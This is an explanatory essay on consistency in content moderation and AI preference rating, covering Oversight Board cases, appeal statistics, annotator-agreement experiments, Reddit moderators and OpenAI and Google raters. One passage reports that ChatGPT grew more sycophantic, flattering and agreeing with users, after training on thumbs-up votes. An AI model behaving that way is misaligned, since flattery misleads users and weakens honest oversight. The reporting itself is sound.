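The Board did not accept that the missing exception fully explained the removal, and thought the post should have stayed up even without the exception. Facebook's internal guidance defined a call to action in support of a dangerous organisation as asking people to do something to further the organisation or its cause. The user had suggested hunger strikes, protests, reading groups and memes, but these concerned one man's treatment in prison, which the Board saw as plainly a human rights discussion. The moderators could have seen protests on behalf of a designated person as support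 for him, and Facebook's general approach was to remove posts expressing support unless an exception applied.

According to Facebook, the moderators faithfully applied a defective rulebook. The Board concluded that they and Facebook also read "support" too broadly. Two decisions are too few to show which reading was common among moderators.

Facebook restored the post on 23 April 2021, and the Board later formally overturned the removal. Neither moderator had any part in the outcome. In August, Meta committed to restoring the missing guidance in full. The exception was restored because a user appealed and the Board happened to choose that appeal.

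### One mistake and 215 appeals

Software can also spread a single moderator's mistake. Meta's Media Matching Service keeps banks of images that reviewers have already judged. It converts each image into a hash, a string of data that identifies the image, and uses it to look for copies elsewhere on the platform. Depending on the bank, it can then delete the copies, put a warning on them or leave them alone.

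The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) concerned a parody of the crest of Colombia's national police. It showed three officers beating a person on the ground, with a caption that Meta translated as "Baton and Kick". A user had posted it in September 2020, during protests over a police killing. Sixteen months later the matching system removed it because a reviewer had mistakenly added the cartoon to an image bank for criminal organisations.

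As a safeguard against this, two reviewers were supposed to agree before an image entered that kind of bank. Either two people made the same mistake or the safeguard failed. Meta told the Board how many copies the software had removed but did not allow it to publish the number.

Users appealed against 215 of the removals, and in 210 of those appeals reviewers found that the cartoon broke no rule. But each successful appeal restored only one post and left the cartoon in the bank. The appeals triggered an alert to Meta's engineers, but Meta had still not removed the image about a month later, when the Board raised the case.

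In this case, Meta rejected the user's appeal, but cited its policy on violence and incitement instead of the one on dangerous organisations. It later admitted that both decisions had been wrong.

The original error looks like an ordinary slip, since Meta found no rule that the cartoon broke and the Board did not blame unclear wording. The software then repeated the error consistently. Someone who examined the removals without knowing about the bank might infer that many moderators disapproved of jokes about the police, when only one or two people may have made the original decision.

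In practice, the reviewers on appeal had the final say over individual posts, but they had no way to correct the bank. Their 210 correct decisions had less effect than a single incorrect decision until the Board selected the case and Meta reversed all the remaining removals. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* later described early tests of a "hygiene sweep", which would use appeals to find patterns in wrongful removals. Such a tool would give reviewers' decisions some influence over the bank, even if nobody asked the reviewers for their opinion.

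### How often appeals succeed

The Oversight Board's *2023 Annual Report* (2024) records that the Board overturned Meta's original decision 90% of the time that year. The Board's cases are an even more selective sample than ProPublica's. Its *2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 558,235 appeals and 65 decisions in 2024, or roughly one decision for every 8,600 appeals. The Board looks for cases that reveal a wider problem, which a correct decision about an ordinary insult rarely does.

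Meta has also reversed many of its decisions before the Oversight Board rules on them. Of the Board's 65 decisions in 2024, 31 were summary decisions, which the Board issues only when Meta has already reversed its decision on a post, according to its *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* page. Meta had also reversed itself before the Board ruled in the cases about the rats, Öcalan and the police cartoon, although those were full decisions.

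Europe has a larger set of outside reviews. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, users can take a dispute to a certified out-of-court body, which checks whether the platform followed its own policies. Appeals Centre Europe is one such body, and its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers April 2025 to March 2026. Where the centre could review the content, it overturned 1,714 platform decisions and upheld 1,193, an overturn rate of 59%. For Facebook the rate was 55%, both for posts it had removed and for posts it had left up.

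The centre also issued 7,378 default decisions in the user's favour because the platform had not supplied the content. Including these would raise the overturn rate to 88%, but they don't show whether a moderator was right.

The overturn rate also depends on who complains. Three organisations that campaign against hate speech or work on media and online safety brought more than 1,000 of the disputes in which the centre reviewed the content, over a third of the total. The centre overturned the platform's decision in 68% of them. It also overturned all of the first 20 decisions it reviewed about racist comments on Instagram after a football match between Liverpool and Galatasaray. An organisation that knows the rules and looks for clear violations will naturally win more often than an annoyed user. Such complaints help find hate speech that platforms have missed, but they make the overturn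 rate even less representative of moderators' work.

Platforms reverse a smaller share of contested decisions when users appeal to them directly than outside bodies do. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reported European Commission figures showing that platforms had reversed about 30% of 165 million contested decisions, while outside bodies had overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved. Different people may take different cases to each, so the gap does not show that platforms are too lenient with themselves.

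None of these rates covers human moderators alone. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* attributes most moderation decisions to machines, so an overturned decision may reflect a classifier's error, a moderator's error or an old mistake in an image bank. An outside reviewer would need the post's history to trace an overturned decision to a person's judgment. The Oversight Board obtained that history in the cases above, but a table of appeal results does not include it.

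The European bodies also have less authority than the Oversight Board. Platforms must engage with them in good faith but do not have to follow their rulings. Appeals Centre Europe sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on the three organisations' disputes and knew of only a handful that the platforms had carried out. In the rest, the platforms had rejected the ruling or not replied, and most of the posts were still online.

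## Experiments on people judging under a written rule

The moderators behind these disputed posts worked under different versions of the rules and with different information. Measuring how much a detailed rule reduces the differences between people's judgments requires giving the same posts to similar people with and without the rule. Researchers who build hate speech classifiers have done this with annotators, the people they pay to label posts for training or testing software.

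### Three sets of instructions for 200 tweets

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, recruited 60 people in Britain through Mechanical Turk, a crowdwork site, and randomly assigned them to three groups of 20. Everyone labelled the same 200 tweets in the same order. People in the own-view group said whether they personally felt each tweet was hateful. People in the guidelines group were told to disregard their own feelings and decide whether each tweet met the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines to consult. The definition group answered the same question as the guidelines group but had only a short definition, which counted a post as hate speech if it was abusive and targeted a protected group or its members.

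| Group | Average agreement between two people | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Own view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Two people giving their own views disagreed on about 26% of the tweets, while two people with the guidelines disagreed on about 6%, so the guidelines removed roughly three-quarters of the disagreement. The short definition did not reduce disagreement, and Röttger and colleagues infer that people given only the definition relied on their own views. This supports Dave Willner's prediction about forty college students told to delete racist speech.

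An earlier experiment had a similar result. In *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* (2017), 25 people judged tweets after reading Twitter's definition of hateful conduct, and 31 judged them without it. Agreement was very low in both groups, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.18 and 0.29. The definition may have influenced people's opinions, since those who had read it wanted to ban 32.6% of the tweets, compared with 17.6% for the others.

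Röttger and colleagues deliberately made the task hard by using only tweets on which one of three earlier annotators had disagreed with the other two. Most posts in a moderator's queue are easier, so a detailed rule has less disagreement to remove. A kappa figure is weak evidence about a rule unless the reader also knows how hard the posts were. For *HateCheck* (2020), ten trained annotators labelled 3,901 test cases that researchers had constructed to be clear-cut, and reached a kappa of 0.93. Annotators who sorted tweets into hateful, offensive and neutral for *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) reached only 0.50.

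The guidelines group also had an easier job than a moderator in Phoenix, because they answered one yes-or-no question under guidelines that did not change and did not have to pick the right offence from a long rulebook. Their 94% probably overestimates how much a rule can get moderators to agree on hard posts.

### The disagreement that remained

A group of 20 contains 190 pairs of people. If one person dissents on a tweet, 19 of those pairs disagree, and if the group splits evenly, 100 do. The guidelines group's 6.3% disagreement could therefore mean that one person dissented on 126 of the 200 tweets, or that the group split evenly on 24, and that it was unanimous on the rest. Lone dissents scattered among different people would look like individual mistakes, while even splits would suggest a gap in the guidelines that people filled in different ways.

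Röttger and colleagues expect some personal judgment to remain under any guidelines, because no guidelines can cover every post and implicit biases may persist even where the guidance is explicit. But nobody in their experiment judged the same tweet twice, so the results cannot separate stable differences between people from noise in any of the groups.

The improvement could have two sources. The most obvious is that people in the own-view group had different beliefs and people in the guidelines group set theirs aside. Clear criteria would also reduce the noise from people with no firm idea of what "hateful" means, who may give one answer today and another next week.

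Practice may also improve agreement. In *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023), annotators who knew Myanmar's politics labelled 100 posts a day for four days. At first, partners judged the same posts independently. Average agreement rose from about 69% to 93% by the fourth round, nearly the same improvement Röttger and colleagues got from detailed guidelines. These are raw percentages, which overstate reliability when hate speech is rare, and the later posts may have been easier. Still, high agreement among experienced moderators may partly come from learning how colleagues read a rule.

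### Judging the same posts twice

In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) asked American crowdworkers to label 50 posts as offensive or not, then label them again two weeks later. Like Röttger and colleagues, they chose posts that had divided earlier annotators. The 16 people who finished both rounds agreed with one another on 68.3% of the posts and with their own earlier answers on 74.4%.

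The disagreement looks much more like noise than like settled views. People contradicted themselves on about 26% of the posts and one another on about 32%, so their own inconsistency could account for most of the disagreement. The six-point gap suggests some stable difference between people, but with so few people and posts, part of it could be chance.

These crowdworkers followed the original project's instructions for labelling offensive language, not a moderator's rulebook. Their results make it plausible that much of the disagreement in Röttger and colleagues' own-view group was also noise, although the two experiments used different posts.

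Abercrombie and colleagues hoped that measuring people's agreement with one another and with their own earlier judgments would also explain why a particular post divided people. They expected a post to be subjective if people disagreed with one another but not with themselves, and ambiguous or difficult if they disagreed with themselves as well. To test this, two researchers classified the posts as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their classifications had no significant relation to the agreement figures. The two researchers also agreed poorly with each other (kappa was 0.26 for the offensive posts), so the fault may lie in either the theory or the test. Having people judge posts twice can show how much noise there is overall, but nobody has yet shown that it can explain why a particular post divides people.

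*ConvAbuse* (Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Rieser, 2021) comes closer to testing people under a detailed rule. Eight gender studies students labelled messages that users had sent to three chatbots. They rated how abusive each message was and recorded its target, the type of abuse and whether the abuse was explicit or implicit. The researchers revised the labelling scheme over three trial rounds and had the students discuss examples with low agreement, but did not force them to agree.

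The students' agreement with one another on whether a message was abusive at all was 0.69 (alpha), while their agreement with their own earlier answers was 0.89 (kappa). The gap suggests that real differences between the students remained despite a detailed scheme and three rounds of practice, although the two measures are not identical and the students may have remembered some of their answers.

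The gap between each student's consistency and the agreement among students was clearest for explicit and implicit abuse. Each student was moderately consistent, but agreement between students was only 0.26. Some may have treated "are you stupid" as implicit because it is phrased as a question, which may only reflect a different understanding of the word. Their disagreement about sexism was more substantive. Some regarded all sexual harassment as sexist because it is rooted in misogyny, while others labelled the two separately. The scheme had not settled this question, so those students applied a view they could defend.

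### Finding stable differences without asking twice

*Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023) collected labels from people in several English-speaking countries. It then put the annotators into random groups 100,000 times and compared agreement between those groups with agreement between countries. Average agreement was 2.62 standard deviations lower between countries than between random groups. Random mistakes should be about as common in one country as in another, so this points to a stable difference between national groups. It makes the charge that Indian moderators are culturally biased more plausible in principle, but it does not show that the bias would persist under a detailed rule.

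In *Venire*, Koshy, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict how each moderator would label a comment, in order to identify in advance which comments would divide a team. This amounts to a test of whether individual moderators have lasting tendencies. If they do, the model should predict disagreement better when given the moderators' identities.

The researchers first used a large set of ratings from people who had judged how toxic comments were without a clear definition of toxicity. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.74 with the raters' identities and 0.69 without them. The researchers then hired 34 crowdworkers to apply a real rule from ChangeMyView, a large discussion forum on Reddit. The rule bans rude or hostile comments and comes with detailed guidelines. This time the model scored 0.62 with the raters' identities and 0.63 without them.

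This is what one would expect if a written rule suppressed people's personal tendencies. But the model had only 3,280 training comments for the ChangeMyView rule, compared with about 80,000 for toxicity, so it may have failed to learn tendencies that were there. People also still disagreed under the rule, because its guidelines required them to judge such things as "excessive passive-aggression".

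### Spotting a feature and finding a violation

Facebook's rulebook tried to replace such judgments with features that anyone could see. Some evidence suggests that this makes people more consistent. In a pilot for *Annotating for Hate Speech* (2020), one group of annotators decided whether comments were hate speech under the definition in Malta's criminal code. Another group answered a series of smaller questions, such as whether a comment was negative, whether it targeted a minority and whether it contained a threat. The researchers then used these answers to determine which comments counted as hate speech. Agreement between annotators, measured by kappa, was 0.54 with the legal definition and 0.69 with the smaller questions.

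But the smaller questions may also change the decision. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, invented four simple codes, for office or school clothing, school meals, dogs in an apartment building and comments in an online forum. Each code prohibited three features, such as high skin exposure or high sugar content. The researchers collected 2,000 pictures or comments for each code and had 20 people judge each item in each of two conditions:

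- In the factual condition, people said whether each of the three features was present. They did not know about the rule. If someone ticked any feature, the researchers counted that as a finding that the item broke the rule.
- In the rule condition, people read the rule and said whether the item broke it. They then ticked the features that justified their answer.

People who judged only the facts produced more violations under all four codes than people who judged whether a rule was broken. The rules consisted only of the features, so the two conditions should logically have led to the same decisions. On average, the share of people finding a violation was less than eight percentage points higher in the factual condition for clothing and comments, and 15 to 20 points higher for meals and dogs. If 11 of 20 people call a dog large but only 8 of 20 say it breaks a rule against large dogs, a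 majority vote would evict the dog in the factual condition and let it stay in the rule condition.

Some of the gap may arise because people checking separate features have several chances to make a mistake, while people answering a single question about the rule have only one. If people wrongly tick each of three absent features 5% of the time, about 14% of harmless items will count as violations. But people who knew the rule also ticked 11 of the 12 individual features less often, so this effect is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

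Balagopalan and colleagues tested some other explanations. "High skin exposure" might mean something different at the office than at a party, so they told another group what setting the clothes were for, without giving the rule. The gap remained. Judging the violation before or after the features also made no significant difference. The researchers suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a wrong answer could harm someone. This is plausible, but they did not test it directly.

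Random individual errors can't easily explain such a consistent gap across thousands of items. The gap is an effect of the question participants were asked. It does not show that any one person was lastingly stricter than another, because different people took part in each condition and the experiment did not measure whether their individual tendencies lasted.

The researchers then trained classifiers on each set of labels and tested them against the decisions of people who had judged the rule directly. Classifiers trained on the factual labels were less accurate and wrongly reported more violations under every code. Using the factual labels reduced accuracy about as much as randomly corrupting 20% to 40% of the labels from direct judgments, or discarding 50% to 95% of the data.

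### What this means for a rulebook of observable features

Under Willner's orange-hat rule, moderators were supposed to decide only whether a hat was orange. Balagopalan and colleagues' result suggests that people who know they are enforcing a rule may still apply it more leniently when a hat is between orange and brown. Human judgment may therefore add some leniency even when a rule is based entirely on visible features.

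The result matters most for the Trust & Safety Professional Association's "information first" decision tree, in which moderators label a post's features and software decides what happens to the post. If moderators treated each label as a question of fact, more posts might come down even though nobody had made the policy stricter. In practice, they would soon learn which labels lead to removal and might apply those labels less often. The leniency would then remain, but the policy owner would find it harder to see.

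Whether leniency is an error depends on the purpose of the rule. Balagopalan and colleagues treat people's direct judgments as the correct target for a classifier. A policy team that wrote a strict rule about threats might prefer the factual answers, because leniency toward borderline threats would leave some real ones up.

The evidence is also weakest for the setting most like moderation. The two conditions differed statistically significantly for only 3.5% of the forum comments, compared with 37.8% of the meals. The participants were not moderators, and their decisions did not affect real users.

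Balagopalan and colleagues also argue that even the annotators in Röttger and colleagues' guidelines group were answering a factual question, because they had to say whether a tweet met the criteria for hate speech, not whether it broke a platform's policy. The annotators might have agreed with each other less, or labeled fewer tweets as hate speech, if they had believed that answering "yes" would get the tweet removed.

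### Moderators who overrule one another on Reddit

Some evidence comes from working moderators. Reddit consists of forums called subreddits, most of which have volunteer moderators who write and enforce their own rules. Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026), in *The Gray Area*, analysed 4.3 million log entries from 24 subreddits over five years. About one case in seven was disputed, meaning that at least one moderator had approved the content and another had removed it.

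Most of these disputes were between a person and an automated program, because the researchers counted programs as moderators. In 87% of the disputed sequences, a program acted first and a person acted last, usually to restore something the program had removed. One program that enforced a ban on transgender topics removed a comment containing the word "entrenched" because it matched the letters "tren". A person who reverses that decision is correcting a crude filter and may interpret the rule the same way other moderators do.

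The researchers give two figures for disputes that involved only people, and the two are hard to reconcile. By one count, these disputes make up 54% of the disputed material, but by the other, only about 8% of disputed sequences began and ended with a person. People contradicted one another in roughly 7% of all the moderation in the log if the first figure is right, or roughly 1% if the second is.

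Even in these disputes, the two moderators did not judge the post independently. The second could usually see what the first had done, and may have known more by then. Some reversals only restored a whole thread that someone had taken down for review. When only one moderator looked at a comment, the log doesn't show whether a colleague would have disagreed. The one-in-seven figure therefore doesn't measure how often moderators disagree, and it can't be used to separate noise from stable differences.

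In the log, moderators who reversed someone else's decision had been moderating for an average of 51 days longer than the moderators they reversed. Alipour and colleagues interpret this as experienced moderators correcting less experienced ones. It may also reflect rank, since a newcomer might hesitate to overrule a senior colleague who was wrong.

A better test is to have moderators judge old comments afresh. Koshy and colleagues knew of only two studies that did this, both using comments from large discussion subreddits. In one, two moderators disagreed on 23% of 222 comments, with a kappa of 0.46. In the other, they disagreed on 13% of 134 comments, although Koshy and colleagues also give this figure as 16%. Disagreement was higher, at 26% and 28%, when the researchers compared the new judgments with the original decisions. A different moderator might have made the original decision, or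 the same one might have made it in more of a hurry, so this comparison also mixes stable differences between moderators with noise.

Moderators may not notice how often they disagree. Koshy and colleagues interviewed eight moderators, and five thought disagreements were rare in their communities. Some had small teams or simple rules, so they may be right. But a ChangeMyView moderator pointed out that moderators seldom hear about each other's decisions.

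Reddit's volunteer moderators are an imperfect proxy for Facebook's contractors because they often help write the rules and can discuss hard cases with the people who wrote the rest. Contractors have a longer rulebook, less say in it and an accuracy score to maintain. These differences might lead them to agree more often without sharing an understanding of the rule. Platforms seldom publish the figures needed to test this. The 92% accuracy score in Phoenix measured moderators' agreement with an auditor rather than with one another. Facebook must have had data on agreement between moderators, since it often sent the same post to several of them.

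## Preference raters at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI disclosed more than Facebook about how often its workers agreed with one another. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on the preferences of about 40 contractors, called labellers. Most information about Google's raters comes from the workers themselves and from leaked documents.

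### OpenAI's forty labellers

OpenAI found the labellers through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. It gave applicants a screening test and chose people who were good at recognising potentially harmful answers and sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups. The researchers presumably decided which answers in the test were harmful, so the successful applicants had probably shown that they judged harm much as the researchers did. Facebook had got a similar match more or less by accident when recent graduates in California moderated posts by American students.

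Labellers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. The researchers used every pair in a ranking as a comparison, so a ranking of nine answers gave them 36 comparisons. They wrote detailed instructions for each task, trained the labellers and answered their questions in a shared chat room. The labellers therefore had far better access to the people who wrote their rules than moderators in Phoenix did, who had to pass their questions to a team leader. Labellers could skip a prompt if it was very unclear what the user wanted. Otherwise they inferred the user's intention and relied on the instructions and "their best judgment", which is close to a residual clause.

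The researchers at first asked whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but labellers had to guess too much about how someone would use it. Abusive text, for example, is harmful coming from a chatbot but can help to train a filter against abuse. The researchers later switched to more specific questions, such as whether an answer contained violence, denigrated a protected class or was inappropriate for a customer assistant. Facebook had likewise moved from discomfort to visible features. Violence is fairly easy to spot in a text, but two labellers can still disagree about what a customer assistant should say. The chat room gave labellers a chance to influence such changes, but it is unclear whether labellers prompted this one.

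### When helpfulness and harmlessness conflict

OpenAI's researchers gave labellers different priorities at different stages for requests that could cause harm. While collecting training data, they put helpfulness first, because doing otherwise required difficult design decisions that they left for later. In the final evaluations, they told labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, which they said was what they really cared about. If a user asked for a message to frighten a former girlfriend, a labeller should therefore prefer an effective message when producing training data but a refusal in the final evaluations.

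A rater who worked on both stages could therefore reverse an earlier choice without changing their mind. A researcher who compared the two choices without knowing about the instructions would probably mistake the reversal for noise.

### How often people preferred the same answer

The labellers who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45. As with moderators, the figure alone does not show whether they disagreed because of mistakes or different tastes.

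The researchers were no more consistent than the labellers. Ouyang and colleagues took their benchmark from an earlier OpenAI project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), in which people compared summaries of texts. Researchers on that project agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and with labellers at about the same rate. Agreement between researchers fell to about 65% on the hardest comparisons and was about 80% on the easiest, or about 95% where they had discussed them.

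OpenAI's own researchers would have missed the 95% target that Cognizant used in Phoenix if they had been audited against one researcher's choices. Preference raters probably see fewer easy cases than moderators do, because the two answers they compare often come from similar models and may both follow the rules.

Some of the disagreement on the summaries was noise. When the researchers took the majority choice of three labellers, the labellers' agreement with them rose from 72% to 77%, which suggests that some individual mistakes cancelled out. The remaining disagreement could reflect differences in taste, errors that several labellers shared or the researchers' own inconsistency.

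### Labellers who supplied no training data

A model trained on the choices of 40 people might please only those 40. To test this, OpenAI hired a second group of labellers from the same two companies, without a screening test, and kept their choices out of the training data. The second group preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the older GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first group did. Its members also agreed with one another more often, 77.3% of the time. So labellers don't seem to have needed the screening test to agree with one another, though the two groups may have rated different comparisons.

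Ouyang and colleagues also divided their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four groups and tested the models on the choices of the fifth. The models correctly predicted 69.6% of the fifth group's choices, compared with 72.4% of the training groups' choices.

The small drop suggests that the groups resembled one another, but individual labellers could still have differed widely. Suppose half the labellers in every group always prefer the shorter answer and half always prefer the longer one. A model trained on four groups would predict the fifth group's choices as well as it predicts those of the other four, even though every labeller has a strong and lasting preference.

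The test was also weak evidence of what other users would like, because both sets of labellers came from the same companies. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, "mostly our labelers and researchers", rather than to human values more broadly. The researchers' preferences entered through the instructions and probably through the screening test. The labellers' own preferences mattered most where the instructions left a choice open.

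### Google's raters

Google gets raters from several contractors, including GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary. In 2025 Varsha Bansal of the Guardian interviewed ten current and former GlobalLogic workers for an article. Casilli (2025), a sociologist quoted in the article, reproduces it in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*. GlobalLogic started with 25 "super raters" in 2023 and expanded the team to almost 2,000 people, mostly in the United States. Many had been teachers or writers, and a few had doctorates in physics. Super raters earned at least $21 an hour and generalists at least $16.

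One worker described getting a prompt and two answers, choosing the answer that best fitted the guidelines, and rating it for any violations. This is narrower than choosing the answer she liked, because she had to work out what the writers of the guidelines would prefer, much as a moderator in Phoenix had to predict the auditor's decision. She also said the guidelines changed too quickly for raters to apply them consistently.

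Another rater at first had 30 minutes for each task, and later 15, to read, fact-check and rate answers of about 500 words each. Reading two such answers at 250 words a minute takes four minutes, which leaves 11 of the 15 for fact-checking and rating. That is much longer than the 30 seconds Miguel spent on a post, but moderators seldom have to check whether a page of medical advice is true. In 2023 some of Google's raters had deadlines as short as three minutes, according to a Bloomberg report quoted by OSnews.

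Managers also gave conflicting instructions about speed. They first told Rebecca Jackson-Artis, a writer who joined in late 2024, to put quality before quantity. Days later they said the opposite, and after two months a supervisor told her to "just get the numbers done".

Google's guidelines for Bard, the chatbot that preceded Gemini, suited hurried work. Raters were to look for misleading content using their existing knowledge or a quick web search, without "a rigorous fact check" (Fortune, 2023). In one example, an answer about Michael Jackson dated the film *Moonwalker* to 1983, five years too early, which the guidelines classed as a minor error. That is reasonable for a film, but Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* describes another training example in which raters had to judge the chatbot's recommended doses of lisinopril, a blood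 pressure drug.

### Settling disagreements in a meeting

GlobalLogic checked ratings by giving the same case to other raters. If their ratings differed, the raters held a consensus meeting. One worker said that in practice "the more domineering of the two bullied the other into changing their answers". Casilli told the Guardian that people with more cultural capital or motivation may sway the group.

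Such a meeting can be useful because one rater may have noticed a false claim that the other missed. A rater can also argue for a rating and win, whereas Facebook's front-line moderators never got to argue for their decisions.

The final ratings no longer show how much the raters disagreed. Suppose two raters judge the same 1,000 comparisons and at first agree on 730, about the same rate as OpenAI's labellers. If the more forceful rater prevails in every meeting, the final ratings will show complete agreement, even though one person's opinion settled all 270 disputed cases. They would also show complete agreement if the two had corrected each other's mistakes. Google could tell the difference only by keeping the first ratings and recording who gave way.

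### Rating prompts outside one's expertise

Google's guidelines used to tell raters to skip a task if they lacked critical expertise, for instance in coding or mathematics. Android Authority, citing TechCrunch, reports that new guidelines in December 2024 told them to "not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge" but to rate the parts they understood and add a note that they lacked knowledge of the field. One super rater told the Guardian about being given questions on astrophysics and mathematics despite having "no knowledge" of either.

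A rater who knows no astrophysics can still notice that an answer is badly organised or ignores the question. If both answers are well organised and on topic, though, the rater may well choose the one that sounds more confident. Other non-experts may do the same, so they could all agree on the wrong answer and never need a consensus meeting. Google can discount such ratings if someone there uses the note.

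The old rule also gave raters a little control over their work, since they could decide they weren't competent to judge. Jackson-Artis, who had no medical training, had to enter details of chemotherapy options for bladder cancer. She imagined someone who had just received the diagnosis sitting in a car and searching for the information she was editing.

### A settled question and an open one

Like Facebook's rulebook, raters' guidelines are usually confidential and become public through leaks. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that Scale AI left at least seven of Google's confidential manuals open to anyone with the link. Leaked safety guidelines from Surge AI, whose contractors help train models such as Anthropic's Claude, cover medical advice, hate speech and violence. According to Futurism, they leave difficult decisions to contractors.

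Some rules leave the rater little to decide. In April 2025 GlobalLogic gave its raters new guidelines that allowed a model to repeat hate speech, harassment or sexually explicit material as long as the model had not generated it. Rachael Sawyer, a rater in Texas, said that "as long as the user uses a racial slur, the model can repeat it". The model may quote a slur when summarising an abusive message that the user has pasted in, but may not supply one if the user only describes the message.

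People disagree about whether the word itself is harmful or whether the harm depends on who introduces it, and this rule settles the question for raters. It is also easy to apply, because they only have to check who used the word first. Google told the Guardian that its hate speech policies had not changed, but in December 2024 it had added an exception to its public policy for cases where substantial benefits to the public outweigh the harm, as in art or education. To apply that exception directly, raters would have to weigh benefits against harms, often without knowing why the user asked. The guideline replaced this judgment with a check of something visible in the text, as Willner had done with orange hats.

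OpenAI left more to raters' judgment in a guide that Cox (2026) quotes in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*. Hundreds of contractors on the project review real ChatGPT conversations. The guide describes an excellent answer as helpful and accurate, in a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Suppose a user writes that their partner has moved out and asks how to end a joint lease. One answer starts with two sentences of sympathy, and another goes straight to the lease. Both could be clear, natural and correct, so the rater has to decide how much warmth is appropriate.

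Other instructions narrow the choice somewhat, since OpenAI also wants ChatGPT to flatter users less and avoid presenting itself as human. But some readers will find the sympathy comforting, and others will find it intrusive from a machine. Raters from one country may largely agree with one another but disagree with users elsewhere, as Facebook's moderators in California and India probably did about kissing.

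Project Lily collects more information about a rater's reasons than a choice between two answers would. The contractor reads the prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, and then rates and criticises a set of answers. If two raters disagree about the lease, their summaries may show that one thought the user wanted comfort and the other thought they wanted legal help. From their choices alone, OpenAI could not tell this difference in interpretation from a difference in taste.

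### What a rating counts for

Google told the Guardian that ratings help measure how well its systems work but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". Measurement can still affect what a company releases, since it may hold back a new version that raters dislike. Jackson-Artis said that she entered information into the model, so at least one worker understood the job as more than measurement. Google decides how to use the ratings, and a rater who chooses the better of two answers may never learn whether the choice had any effect.

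In April 2025, OpenAI began to train ChatGPT partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes the company's later admission that this weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. If raters' choices contributed to that signal, their objections to flattery counted for less after the change, even if the raters were as careful as before.

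Some raters respond to their lack of influence by not trying to pick the best answer. In *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), one contractor who had worked for several AI companies described choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst answer. Random choices add noise, but deliberately bad ones would look more like a stable difference between raters. A developer could then mistake an objection to the work for an unusual taste in answers. The contractor doubted that the sabotage made much difference because hundreds of other people were rating too.

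### Raters who tried to be heard

Some people took the job hoping to influence the rules. Dr. Harbin, a former GlobalLogic worker on Gemini, told The Christian Science Monitor that she had wanted "to create more ethical guidelines" for the technology. She compared the actual work to grading a school paper plagiarised from the internet. She and about five other GlobalLogic workers described the experience as disheartening.

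The best-documented attempt at collective influence was about pay. *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges* (Eidelson, 2025) describes a complaint that the Alphabet Workers Union filed with the American labour board in February 2025. Ricardo Levario, who led tasks on a team of super raters, had circulated a union survey on pay and conditions. According to the complaint, GlobalLogic then restricted what staff could discuss on internal forums and fired Levario for breaking the new policy. In a recording that the union shared, a manager encourages employees to post memes but says that fairness, money and days off are better discussed one-to-one. Google replied that Hitachi employed the workers and was responsible for their conditions.

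Later that year GlobalLogic dismissed more than 200 people working on Google's AI products. Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*, citing a Wired report, links the dismissals to demands for better pay and an attempt to unionise. The workers alleged retaliation, but GlobalLogic had been cutting staff since the start of the year, so the cause remains disputed. By September about 1,500 raters were left. Bitter (2026) reported in *Uber & Google AI training contractors tell of long hours* that contractors who trained AI for the two companies were still complaining of opaque dismissals in June 2026.

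None of these disputes was mainly about what makes a good answer. Still, a rater who saw Levario lose his job over a survey might hesitate to complain about a guideline in the same forum. GlobalLogic's raters could argue with one another in consensus meetings, but there is little sign that they could argue with Google. OpenAI's labellers in 2022 at least shared a chat room with the researchers.

### One contractor for both industries

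Sama, an outsourcing firm with an office in Nairobi, supplied moderators to Facebook and labelled text for OpenAI. A Time investigation published in January 2023 found that workers in Kenya had earned $2 an hour to make ChatGPT less toxic, according to Bloomberg, as quoted by FlowingData. Labelling toxic text is closer to moderation than to choosing the more helpful of two answers, because the worker decides whether a passage belongs in a forbidden category.

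At GlobalLogic, one person could do both jobs in turn. Sawyer joined in 2024 as a "writing analyst" and began by rating Gemini's summaries of meetings and chats. She occasionally had to flag violent or sexually explicit material the model had produced. Over time this became her entire job, and she had about ten minutes for each task. Neither her job title nor the job description had mentioned moderation.

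### AI systems as raters

A developer can also give a language model the guidelines and ask which of two answers fits them better. Anthropic introduced a method of this kind in 2022, in which a model compares answers under a list of written principles and its choices help train another model. A model can read far more answers than a person can, and the developer can change its instructions without retraining thousands of contractors.

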